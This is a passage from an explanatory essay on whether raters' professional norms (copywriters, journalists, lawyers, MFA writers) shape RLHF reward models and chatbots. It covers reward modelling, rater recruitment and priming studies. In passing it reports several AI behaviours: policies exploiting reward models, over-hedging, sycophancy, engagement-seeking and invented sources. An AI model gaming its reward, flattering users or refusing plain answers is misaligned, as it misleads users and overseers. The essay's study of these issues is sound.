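# How the Professional Incentives of Labelers Get Baked Into Reward Models

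## How human ratings train a chatbot, and who gives them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on people's judgments of its answers. Companies pay people, called labelers or raters, to read two or more answers to the same request and mark the better one. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like the ones they chose. Many raters now come from trades such as journalism, screenwriting, advertising and law, which have their own standards of good work, and those standards may carry over into the chatbot's answers.

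Take a former copywriter who now rates answers for a living. A user has asked how a heat pump works, and both answers on her screen are correct. One starts with a definition. The other starts with the odd fact that freezing air still has heat in it, and she picks that one, because years of writing advertisements taught her that a reader who drifts off in the first line does not come back. Nobody asked her to reward openings. Her habit is an occupational norm: a standard that a person learns in a trade and goes on applying when nobody is paying for it. For that norm to change how the chatbot writes, four things have to be true:

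1. Her trade gives its members standards that they carry into the rating job.
2. Those standards lead them to choose differently from other people who see the same answers.
3. The model that learns from the choices picks up the difference instead of losing it among everybody else's.
4. Training against that model moves the chatbot's own writing in the same direction.

The claim fails if any of these fails. Her choice could also come from the incentives of the rating job itself, such as pay, speed and passing review, or from the company telling its raters that it wants lively openings.

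### From a choice to a trained model

The best-known public account of the process is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It describes how the company turned GPT-3, which had only learned to predict the next word of internet text, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling firm. The contractors first wrote their own answers to prompts, the text that users type in, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.

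Next, contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers from best to worst, most of them written by models that had been through the first stage. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair records which of two answers the contractor preferred, and these records make up the preference data. To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each.

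Preference data cover only the answers that somebody has read. To score new ones, OpenAI trained a second language model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning pairwise contests into scores, links these numbers to the raters' choices. In words, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on how far A's score is ahead of B's. In symbols:

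P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Here x is the prompt and r(x, A) is the score of answer A to that prompt. An answer has a 50 percent chance of winning if the scores are equal, about 73 percent if it leads by one point, and about 88 percent if it leads by two. The score gap d equals the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −ln P(chosen beats rejected) over all the pairs. This quantity is large for pairs where the reward model scored the rejected answer higher, so those pairs do the most to push the scores toward the rater's order. Adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing, because only the gaps between scores matter.

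Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally correct answers and choose the one with the livelier opening 65% of the time. The score gap that best fits those choices is ln(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62, so a reward model that can recognize a lively opening will tend to add about that much for it. The formula includes no information about who chose or why, so it treats a copywriter's vote for a good first line the same way as a colleague's vote against a factual error.

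In the last stage OpenAI trained the chatbot itself, which researchers call the policy, on about 31,000 customer prompts. The policy wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization changed the policy so that high-scoring answers became more likely. This stage needed no human ratings. In its basic form, the quantity that the policy learns to maximize is the score minus a penalty:

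r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here y is the answer, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives it, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the model from the first stage would have given it. The penalty grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. OpenAI included it because a policy optimized for the score without limit finds answers that score well but are not good. A smaller β allows stronger optimization, so whatever the reward model has learned, including a bias toward openings, can affect the chatbot more.

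Those few dozen people had a large effect. OpenAI's labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a set of labelers, not to human preferences in general, and that the instructions, the people giving them and the setting of a paid job had all influenced those preferences. They also suspected that one of the instructions had led the model to hedge too much on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. OpenAI had told its labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a readiness to admit what one does not know, so the labelers may have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to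 favor them too. The researchers did not test this, and the standard came from the company's instructions rather than from a profession. But a professional habit like the copywriter's would also have to reach the chatbot through labelers' ratings and the reward model.

In the same paper, OpenAI tested how much a reward model depends on which people supplied its ratings. It divided its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time, and the choices of the group left out 69.6 percent of the time. The drop is small, so most of what the models learned was common to the whole pool. But the pool was fairly uniform. OpenAI had picked these people for agreeing with its researchers and for handling sensitive material well, and all of them worked from its instructions. The comparison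 doesn't show what would happen with a pool drawn largely from one profession.

### What has changed since 2022

Developers still buy human comparisons, now on a larger scale, but people no longer supply all the comparisons used in training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the business as of 2026. A developer signs a contract with a data company, they agree on a long instruction document, and the ratings arrive in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. A contract of around $500,000 is considered small. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training the reward model. A slight preference for a nicer opening can then count as much as a firm rejection of a wrong answer.

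Some preference data no longer need a human rater. In mathematics, a program can check which answer is correct and mark it as the winner. With AI feedback, a language model compares the answers instead of a person. Lambert notes that many new projects use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model to avoid collecting human data. Nobody outside the companies that build the latest models knows how much they rely on human versus AI judgments. AI feedback weakens the claim that raters' occupational norms shape reward models, since copywriters no longer make the comparisons. They may still have some influence, because the judging model may have learned from earlier human ratings.

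People now also write difficult prompts and rubrics, which are lists of criteria by which a person or a model grades an answer. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes the opening of Josh Dzieza's feature *You Could Be Next*, which The Verge and New York Magazine ran in March 2026. The opening follows Katya, who had struggled as a freelance journalist, moved into content marketing, watched AI take over much of that work, and then clicked on an advertisement for copywriting jobs at $45 an hour. She ended up working for Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers. According to Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, her job was to write prompts for a chatbot, the ideal response to each, and the criteria for judging other responses.

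Katya closely resembles the imagined copywriter, but this account of her work doesn't include choosing between two answers. A trade's standards can still reach the model through her work, and more directly. A rubric puts a standard in writing, so a grader can apply it to every answer that follows, whereas a comparison conveys the standard through one choice at a time, mixed with everything else that differs between the two answers.

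### Who does the rating now

During 2025 and 2026, the companies that supply raters recruited heavily among professionals. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) named Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as firms that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, some for hundreds of dollars an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) added DataAnnotation, Micro1 and Scale AI's platform Outlier, and reported that such firms also place journalists and media producers on work for OpenAI, Meta and others. Handshake, a job portal that universities offer their students, has become another recruiting channel. The shift from general crowdworkers to professionals is one of degree. Scale AI told a reporter in early 2025 that its recruiting of journalists was not new, and Mercor still hires what it calls generalists to look for errors in AI search output.

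That reporter's article, Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025), describes in the most detail what journalists do in these jobs. Eliza Partika, a freelancer in California, worked for Outlier in 30-minute blocks. She read real, anonymized conversations with products such as ChatGPT and Meta AI and graded the chatbot's replies against a rubric. If a user had asked for a cover letter, she checked that it used the experience the job description called for and that its grammar and tone were right. All the Outlier workers in the article said that fact-checking took up much of their time, and many likened it to spot-checking a news story for names, figures and stated facts. A journalist's training may therefore push ratings toward accuracy at least as much as toward a gripping first paragraph.

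Journalists hired to train AI do not always use their journalism skills. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* profiles four. Khaleda Khan spent six months at xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, where she corrected unnatural phrasing and traced how the model had come to make up facts. Darius Osborne labels AI-generated videos for Meta and said he felt he was "not using journalism skills at all." Bisma Farooq took commission-based work on image anonymization and language detection for Invisible Technologies. Bettina Blass, in Germany, wrote rules for a tool that turns press releases into news articles, and had to teach it the inverted pyramid, the convention of putting the most important facts first. In her case, a newsroom norm entered an AI product through written instructions rather than ratings.

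Screenwriters do work closer to the copywriter's. Robin Palmer, who works 30 hours a week on creative-writing projects through Mercor, told CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* that she looks at structure, characterization and clunky transitions, much as she would with a student. In *I Work in Hollywood*, an essay WIRED published with the Economic Hardship Reporting Project, Fowler (2026) reports 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months. The magazine version, Fowler's *Hollywood Ending* (2026), says the tasks included judging whether a chatbot's tone was natural or flat. Others had nothing to do with screenwriting, such as finding group photographs of strangers and removing people from them one at a time. Longreads (2026) reprints a passage in which Fowler is typing rubrics into a shared database when a project vanishes without notice.

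Job listings show which trade standards the companies want. In its *Writing Expert* listing, Mercor seeks novelists, journalists and essayists with at least ten years' experience to evaluate outputs for "literary quality, structure, tone, and thematic depth"; it will also consider editors and speechwriters. xAI's *Writing Specialist* listing covers a dozen kinds of writer, with separate entry requirements for each. Lawyers need a law degree and five years of practice or teaching. Copywriters must document results such as an increase of 30 percent or more in the share of readers who buy or sign up. Those hired label and refine Grok's text for "clarity, structure, engagement, and domain-specific accuracy." A copywriter at xAI who rates the answer with the better hook higher is therefore following both a trade habit and the employer's stated wishes, and either motive would produce the same label.

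Pay varies widely, even within one firm:

| Worker | Firm | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance reporter grading chatbot replies | Outlier | $17–20 on most projects | Nieman Lab |
| Recent journalism graduate | Outlier | about $35 | Nieman Lab |
| Generalists checking AI search output | Mercor | $50 | CBS News |
| Specialist writers, US-based | xAI | $45–125 | xAI |
| Published novelists, journalists and essayists | Mercor | $75–100 | Mercor |
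| Psychiatry experts | Mercor | up to $350 | CBS News |

### What the companies keep private

No developer of a leading model appears to have published a breakdown of its raters by occupation. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with fully open human preference data and an account of how it collected them. The most popular models learn from data made by what Lambert calls "professional workforces," but who these workers are and how their workplace shapes the data remain open questions.

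The workers can do little to fill the gap. According to CBS News, they must sign non-disclosure agreements, and the job listings they answer usually do not name the AI developer. Katya did not know whose model she was helping to train. Anthropic states in its Claude Opus 4.8 system card that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing," but the paragraph, which ConductAtlas reproduces, does not list their occupations. The nearest thing to a description of a whole pool of workers is one person's memory of one workplace. Khan recalled in the Reuters Institute article that people from the humanities outnumbered people from tech among her colleagues at xAI.

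The missing numbers matter because a profession's influence on the reward model depends on its share of the comparisons. Suppose that copywriters always choose the livelier opening and that everyone else splits evenly. If copywriters make 2 percent of the comparisons, the lively opening wins 51 percent of the time, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a gap of only 0.04 points. If they make 40 percent, it wins 70 percent of the time and the gap is 0.85. Job listings and interviews show that copywriters, journalists and screenwriters are in the pools, but they don't show which share is closer to the truth, or whether a particular person's ratings ever reached a reward model.

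Lambert lists prefix bias among the common problems in preference data and does not tie it to any profession. In prefix bias, the beginning of an answer has too much influence on which answer a rater chooses. A chatbot's obvious preference for strong openings would therefore not show that copywriters had rated its answers.

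## What an occupation can put into a rating

A complete list of raters' occupations would not show which ratings came from the occupation. A copywriter who picks the livelier opening may have liked lively writing since childhood. The term "professional incentives" loosely covers at least five different things, which differ in what would have to change for the rating to change.

| Source of the rating | What it is | What would have to change |
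|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Seeing an error or a merit that others miss | What other raters know: given the same facts, they would choose as the professional does |
| Occupational norm | A trade's standard of good work, such as the copywriter's liking for strong openings | The rater's idea of good work |
| Career incentive | What the home trade rewards or punishes, such as promotion or a lawsuit | The consequences in that trade |
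| Task incentive | What the rating job rewards or punishes | The pay, the time limit or the review |
| Personal background | Age, schooling, politics or taste that is common in a trade but was not learned there | The person: someone with the same background in another trade would choose the same way |

Career incentives seldom affect a rating directly, since a newspaper can't promote a reporter for a rating it never sees. But years of being paid for clicks or punished for mistakes can leave a habit that continues after the rewards and punishments stop. An incentive created that habit, but by then it is an occupational norm.

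### Hard cases

Suppose a doctor compares two answers about medicine for a feverish toddler and marks down the one that gives an adult dose. A rater without medical training would probably do the same if she had a dosing chart, so the doctor's choice reflects expertise. Now suppose the dosing error is too small to do harm, and the answer that contains it is much clearer than the other. The lay rater with the chart may prefer the clearer answer, while the doctor still rejects it. They have the same facts but weigh them differently, and the doctor's extra strictness may come from a norm of medicine.

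A marketer may prefer a hook because they know that readers of advertisements leave quickly. One way to test this is to show the other raters the figures on how quickly those readers leave. If they still choose the plain answer, because a person who has just asked a question will probably read the reply, then knowledge doesn't explain the marketer's choice. The instructions might explain it. xAI's job listing mentions engagement, so the test there would be to remove that word from the instructions and see whether the marketer's choices change. If they don't, the remaining explanation is a norm or a personal taste, perhaps the taste that led the person into marketing.

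Journalists want named sources. In a newsroom, an unsourced claim can lead to a published correction that hurts the reporter's career. A journalist rating a chatbot's answers doesn't face that risk, so if they still mark down "officials say", they are following a professional norm without the career incentive behind it. The norm also suits chatbots less well than newspapers, because a language model can invent a named source, and a rater who rewards the name without checking it may reward a fabrication.

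The lawyer who rewards hedging is harder to classify. Laws differ from place to place, so "It depends on where you live" may be correct, in which case the preference reflects expertise. The test therefore needs a question with the same answer everywhere. If the lawyer still prefers the hedged answer, the reason could be a professional habit of never overstating a case, a fear of liability carried over from legal practice, or an instruction like the one OpenAI gave its InstructGPT labelers to reward epistemic humility. Telling the lawyer that no client will rely on the answer removes the fear of liability, and dropping the instruction removes the company's influence.

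Finally, a rater picks whatever the reviewer will approve. This is a task incentive, and it should disappear if the company stops reviewing the work or uses a reviewer with different tastes. But it can look like an occupational norm. If the reviewers are all former editors, raters from every trade may learn to choose what an editor would choose. A survey of the raters' occupations would miss this norm because it comes from the reviewers.

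Changing the task is not enough to separate a professional norm from personal background. Journalists may prefer formal English because of journalism, or because most of them went to university. Researchers could compare them with graduates in other jobs, but the two groups might still differ in unmeasured ways. They could also follow the same people from before their training until after it. A third method is to randomly vary how much people are thinking about their profession.

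### Whether a norm stays active outside the job

Economists have used the third method to study honesty. For *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal recruited 128 employees of a large international bank to take an online survey. The employees had worked in banking for an average of 11.5 years. Some, chosen at random, answered seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them, while the rest answered seven questions about other things, such as how much television they watched. Psychologists call this kind of reminder priming.

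Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results. They knew in advance which side would win about $20 on each toss, and they were paid only if their total winnings were at least as high as those of a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial. Nobody could identify an individual liar, but an honest group should report about 50 percent wins. The employees who had answered questions about television reported 51.6 percent. Those who had answered questions about their work reported 58.2 percent, and the researchers estimated that 26 percent of them had cheated.

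The questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had similar knowledge and backgrounds, and both faced the same payments for the task. These factors therefore can't easily explain the difference. The work questions might have reminded people of bonuses, in which case a career incentive could explain it. But the effect was about the same for traders and asset managers, whose pay is more competitive, as for support staff. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the bank's culture weakened the norm of honesty. They found no significant effect of work questions on 133 employees in other industries, or of questions about banks on 222 students.

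Vranka and Houdek (2015), in *Many faces of bankers' identity*, accepted the numbers but disputed that conclusion. They suggested that the bankers might have been acting out a stereotype, since members of the public expected bank employees to cheat more than prisoners would. Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat* mentions an earlier experiment in which a reminder of an identity that isn't an occupation had a similar effect. Prisoners cheated more after being reminded of their criminal past. A rater hired as a journalist might likewise grade the way she thinks the company expects a journalist to grade.

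Vranka and Houdek also suggested that the leisure questions had made bankers more honest, rather than the work questions making them less honest. *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us* (Collins, 2022) gives figures that fit this reading, although Collins thinks the whole result is noise. After leisure questions, employees in other industries reported 59.8 percent wins and students 57.9 percent, both well above the bankers' 51.6 percent.

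The larger follow-up found no clear effect. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019, *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*) ran nearly the same task with 1,282 people in five groups. The 620 employees of a bank in the Asia Pacific region reported an average of 5.40 wins in ten tosses when asked questions about work, and 5.30 otherwise. For the 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East, the averages were 5.69 and 5.49. The differences were not statistically significant in either bank or in the three groups of people outside banking.

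The Asia Pacific bank provides stronger evidence than the Middle Eastern one. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the Asia Pacific effect between −0.2 and +0.4 tosses, with 95 percent confidence. That excludes an effect as large as the original, about 0.66 tosses. The range for the smaller Middle Eastern group is about −0.4 to +0.8, so its result is consistent with either no effect or one as large as the original.

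These banks were not a fair sample either. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks took part. Banks with something to hide had good reason to refuse. In a reply that Collins quotes, Cohn and colleagues added that commercial banks may have a different culture from the banks they had studied, which also did trading and investment banking.

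Thinking about work might instead make scientists more honest, since their profession prizes truth. Drupp, Khadjavi and Voss (2024), in *The Truth-Telling of Truth-Seekers*, tested this with 437 scientists, mostly marine scientists from Europe and North America, who tossed a coin four times and earned €5 for each tail they reported. Those first asked about their private lives reported 2.41 tails on average, while those first asked about their work reported 2.24. The difference in averages narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, but the share claiming all four tails fell more clearly, from 16 to 9 percent. A second experiment, with 864 scientists around the world, did not reproduce the effect overall, though it recurred in North America and reversed in Southern Europe and East Asia.

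The table converts the coin-toss results to the percentage of tosses that people reported as wins.

| Group | People | Leisure or private-life questions | Work questions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of an international bank | 128 | 51.6 | 58.2 | Cohn and colleagues |
| Employees in other industries | 133 | 59.8 | 55.8 | Collins |
| Students (asked about banks, not their own work) | 222 | 57.9 | 56.4 | Collins |
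| Bank employees, Asia Pacific | 620 | 53.0 | 54.0 | Rahwan and colleagues |
| Bank employees, Middle East | 148 | 54.9 | 56.9 | Rahwan and colleagues |
| Non-bankers, Asia Pacific | 242 | 54.8 | 58.5 | Rahwan and colleagues |
| Financial regulators, Middle East | 67 | 51.1 | 50.3 | Rahwan and colleagues |
| Financial regulators, Europe | 205 | 52.6 | 52.2 | Rahwan and colleagues |
| Scientists, first experiment | 437 | 60.3 | 56.0 | Drupp and colleagues |

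A missing effect doesn't have to mean a missing norm. Drupp and colleagues use a simple model in which a person's report is a compromise between two standards:

r = (1 − w) · r_private + w · r_professional

Here r is the number of wins the person reports, r_private and r_professional are the numbers that private and professional norms would lead them to report, and w is the weight on the profession, between 0 and 1. A reminder works by raising w, so its effect is the rise in w multiplied by the gap between the two norms. The effect is zero if the norms agree or if w doesn't move. Someone who thinks like a banker all day already has a w near 1, so seven questions can hardly raise it. Ratings depend on how large w is while a person rates, but these experiments measure only how far a reminder can shift it.

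In the first experiment with scientists, questions about work had no effect on people who answered from their usual workplace. Among the 139 who were at home, they lowered the average from 2.53 tails to 2.10. The published figures imply an average of about 2.33 for everyone who was not at home. If being at work had already made those people think as scientists, they should have reported about 2.10 as well.

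The Asia Pacific non-bankers included 38 former bank employees, and the work questions did have a significant effect on them. Rahwan and colleagues drew no firm conclusion because the groups were small, with 16 people in one and 22 in the other.

Medicine has a written norm, which makes it easier to study. Kesternich, Schumacher and Winter (2014), in *Professional norms and physician behavior*, had 132 medical students in Munich divide money between themselves and a receiver, which was another student or a charity. Before starting, 37 of them saw a modern version of the Hippocratic Oath and a question about its importance. They gave 48 percent of the maximum, while the rest gave 33 percent. In other rounds, three other people paid for the receiver's gain, and the students who had seen the oath were again more generous to the receiver. A rater who has learned to put the patient or client first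 might similarly favor the user, even when an answer affects somebody else.

The effect was no longer significant in the last three of the twelve rounds, and the researchers suspected that the reminder was wearing off. The session took about 15 minutes, much less than a rater's working day. All the participants were medical students, so the experiment doesn't show whether the oath would make other people as generous.

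A trade's reputation is a poor guide to its norms. In another task, reported in *Do Professional Norms in the Banking Industry Favor Risk-taking?* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2017), the original 128 bank employees could each invest any part of $200 in an asset with an even chance of returning two and a half times the stake or nothing. Those who had answered questions about their work invested over 20 percent less than the others, and 142 employees of other banks showed a similar drop. If these questions had simply made people act out the stereotype of a risk-taking banker, they should have invested more.

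In *Bad bankers no more?* (Huber and Huber, 2020), 415 finance professionals could earn more by reporting a false number. They were more honest when the instructions described a financial situation than when the instructions were abstract, while 270 students showed no such difference. A neutral setting also made the professionals more honest than the abstract instructions did, so the mention of finance can't fully explain the difference.

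These experiments make it plausible that a professional norm can affect an unrelated task, but the effects are small and vary by bank and country. The experiments also concern lying for money, not judging prose. A rating job may keep people more aware of their profession than a survey does, since Mercor recruits them as novelists or journalists and then has them judge writing. Collins similarly says of banking that a few questions are a poor substitute for months in a workplace.

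### The argument in four premises

The copywriter and her heat pump showed how one norm could reach one chatbot. As a claim about the chatbots that people actually use, the argument has to include the rules of the rating job and an effect that somebody can observe:

1. Raters apply occupational norms when they rate.
2. These norms survive the rules of the rating job.
3. The reward model learns them, and training strengthens them.
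4. They help explain known chatbot habits.

Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument only about 41 percent.

Comparing professionals with other people can test whether raters apply the norms of their occupation. Journalists and people of similar age, schooling and politics would rate the same pairs of answers, with the relevant facts in front of them and no reviewer to please. If the two groups chose alike across many kinds of answers, the premise that raters apply occupational norms would be false for journalists. It would also be false if the groups chose differently but people about to enter journalism school already chose as journalists do, because the difference would then come from their background.

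A norm that shows up in free ratings may still never reach the developer, because instructions can forbid it, reviewers can reject it, and other raters can outvote it. To refute the second premise, researchers would compare the choices professionals make freely with the preference data the company keeps. If the professional difference appears in the free choices but not in the final data, the rules have removed it. Norms that professionals write into rubrics need a separate check.

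The third premise claims that the reward model learns the lawyers' norm and that training a chatbot against it strengthens that norm. Either claim could be false. To test the first, researchers could train two reward models on the same pairs of answers, one with lawyers' choices and one with other people's. If both give new answers the same scores, the reward model has not learned the lawyers' norm. If the scores differ, researchers could test the second claim by training a chatbot against each reward model. Training does not strengthen the norm if the chatbot trained against the lawyers' reward model hedges no more than the other, or if the difference shrinks as training continues.

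The last premise may be false even if the first three are true. The habits in question include sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users who need correction, and engagement-seeking, which means trying to keep people reading or chatting whether or not it helps them. An experiment might show that a copywriter's taste for hooks passes all the way into a small model, while commercial chatbots might get their lively openings from magazine articles in their training text or from a company instruction. Finding another cause would not refute the premise, because a habit can have several causes. The premise would be refuted if a chatbot trained without the professionals' norm, but otherwise in the same way, showed the habit just as strongly.

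## Whether people from different occupations judge the same text differently

Nobody appears to have published a study in which journalists and otherwise similar non-journalists rate the same chatbot answers, which would test the first premise directly. Researchers have compared professionals with other raters on news articles, fiction, supportive conversations and spoken English, and the difference between their ratings varies a lot with the material.

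### News articles

In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020), Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues had four groups rate the credibility of articles about climate and the environment. The groups were three journalists, three climate scientists, 49 students from journalism and media schools, and 26 freelancers from Upwork, the marketplace where OpenAI found some of its labelers. Each journalist had at least seven years of experience, and none specialized in science. Every participant read the same 50 articles and scored each from 1 to 5.

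The researchers averaged the scores within each group and measured how similarly any two groups ranked the articles. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation between the journalists and the scientists was 0.77. The average scores of 15 students or freelancers had a correlation of about 0.87 with the journalists' scores but only 0.72 with the scientists', and averaging 25 raters instead of 15 did not bring them closer to the scientists.

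Three people from one profession don't agree perfectly, so some of the gap between journalists and scientists must come from differences between individuals. A rough calculation from the published agreement within each group suggests that two groups of three would correlate at between 0.86 and 0.92 if they shared a standard. With only 50 articles, the margin of error around the observed 0.77 runs from about 0.63 to 0.86. The two professions probably applied different standards, but the correlations alone don't prove it.

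Their reasons differ more clearly. The experts wrote 147 optional explanations of their scores. Journalists mentioned the outlet's reputation far more than anything else. One called The Hill "a crappy publication" but gave it extra credit because people know the name. Scientists wrote most often about evidence, such as whether an article cited a study and whether the study was sound. When journalists praised an outlet's reputation, their scores were about 0.8 points higher, and no other reason had a statistically clear effect. When scientists complained of poor evidence, their scores were about one point lower.

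These habits led the two groups to rate some articles differently. All three journalists gave a BBC News article a 5, and one of them cited the BBC's name as a reason. All three scientists gave it a 3. One objected to the word "hothouse" in the headline because it suggested runaway warming, which cannot happen on Earth. The scientists rated an article in the Daily Wire, a right-leaning site, 1.67 points higher than the journalists did. A scientist called it reasonable reporting on a study with some problems. The journalists complained that it had no original reporting and that the site had published unreliable articles before.

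The scientist's objection to "hothouse" comes mostly from expertise. A journalist who learned that runaway warming is impossible might lower the score too. Bhuiyan and colleagues suggest that journalists rely on reputation partly because they can't check the science themselves. If so, better information would narrow the gap between their scores and scientists' scores.

Better information might not change the complaint about original reporting. Any reader could see that the Daily Wire article summarized somebody else's study, but going out to get the story is a mark of good work only in journalism. Ratings of short factual reports of events differed in a similar way. A scientist gave one a 3 because it was neutral but offered no insight. Journalists, who regard a brief, neutral account as finished work, gave such reports a 5.

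The groups also had different ideas of impartiality. Scientists usually meant a neutral tone, while journalists more often meant coverage of both sides, and one journalist marked an article down because it had "no opposing/contrarian voices." A journalist who applied that standard when rating chatbot answers could favor one that gives space to a fringe view on a question that scientists consider settled. These examples fit the definition of an occupational norm better than anything else in the study, but they come from a few written comments by three people.

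Learning the trade did not bring journalism students' ratings closer to those of journalists in this study. The average of 15 students had a correlation of 0.85 with the journalists, slightly below the freelancers' 0.89. The students may not yet have learned much of the trade, and they had little room to do better than the freelancers. Still, if journalism courses had given them the profession's standards, they should have been at least as close to the journalists as people without those courses.

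Students and freelancers who were not Democrats also differed more from both groups of experts than those who were. Because climate change divides the American parties, someone who compared journalists with the general public on climate news could mistake a political difference for a professional one.

Ordinary readers judged the articles more like the journalists than like the climate scientists. Replacing 15 lay raters with journalists like these would give a company nearly the same ranking of articles, while replacing them with climate scientists would change it more. A strong professional norm can still have little effect on ratings if most people outside the profession share it.

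That comparison averages many lay raters, which hides how much they differ from one another. One student's ranking correlated with one freelancer's at only about 0.4, while each journalist's correlated with the other two journalists' at about 0.8. Companies often buy only one judgment per comparison, as OpenAI did for most of its InstructGPT data. In that case, a single journalist's judgments would be much more consistent than a single lay rater's.

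### Fiction

The gap is much wider for literary prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 readers who had trained for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree for creative writers, with 516 college-educated readers from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Each reader saw two excerpts of up to 450 words, one by an MFA writer and one by a chatbot, both imitating the same well-known author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Without knowing which was which, readers chose the better-written excerpt and the one closer to the author's style.

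At first the chatbots worked from the same instructions as the human writers, with some examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors and repeated the comparison. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which readers chose the AI excerpt.

| Question | AI version | MFA readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better written | Prompted only | 27 | 57 |
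| Better written | Fine-tuned | 58 | 70 |
| Closer to the author's style | Prompted only | 29 | 51 |
| Closer to the author's style | Fine-tuned | 74 | 80 |

The researchers reported most of these results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the share of choices that went to the AI, then:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The MFA readers' odds ratio of 0.13 for the quality of prompted text means that they chose the AI text about 27 percent of the time, with a margin of error from roughly 20 to 35 percent. For the general readers, the margin runs from 55 to 59 percent, so chance differences between readers can't easily explain the gap.

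Some of the gap may come from clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, MFA readers tended to reject the excerpts that Pangram scored as most machine-like, while general readers showed a much weaker tendency. The number of clichés accounted for about 16 percent of that tendency among MFA readers before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterward.

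The difference could reflect an occupational norm, since writing courses teach people to avoid clichés. It could also reflect expertise, because people who have read less fiction may not know that a phrase is worn out. To separate the two, researchers could underline the clichés for the general readers, who would then have the same information as the MFA readers. If they still chose the prompted AI text as often as before, that would mean they care less about clichés than the MFA readers do.

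The MFA readers may have had another motive for rejecting the AI text. They had written the human excerpts, although nobody judged their own. If they recognized the AI text, they might have voted against it because they did not want a machine to beat a writer, or because they feared for their income. Their switch toward the fine-tuned text is consistent with this, because that text had lost most of the signs that give AI writing away, so they may no longer have known which excerpt to vote against.

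The study also doesn't show that the degree changed their taste, because people who apply to writing programs probably cared about prose before they enrolled. Comparing them with general readers who had also been to college removes only one obvious difference in background.

The MFA readers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement about the quality of prompted text was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers. The general readers' choices mostly cancelled out, leaving a mild preference for the AI that a fairly small group with a consistent taste can outweigh. If a company asked both kinds of reader about the same excerpts, and the MFA readers made about 24 percent of the comparisons, the votes would split evenly.

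With the Bradley–Terry formula, the general readers' choices alone would put the AI excerpt about 0.3 points above the human one, and the MFA readers' choices would put it about one point below. This is the best evidence that a professional group can reverse a preference, not just strengthen or weaken it. But it comes from literary fiction and creative nonfiction, where a writer's training covers exactly what the readers were asked to judge. Someone who asks a chatbot how a heat pump works may not care about a cliché, and the study doesn't show whether MFA readers would still penalize one in that kind of answer.

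### Supportive conversations and spoken English

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, a larger number of crowdworkers and several language models judge 200 real text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. The judges answered 21 questions from four published or newly written schemes for judging empathy, including whether the supporter encourages the other person to say more and whether the supporter gives unrequested advice.

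The experts agreed with one another more than the crowdworkers agreed with them. The two groups also had trouble with different questions. Across the questions, agreement among experts correlated only weakly (0.17) with agreement between crowdworkers and experts. The correlation was 0.67 when Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's language model, took the place of the crowdworkers.

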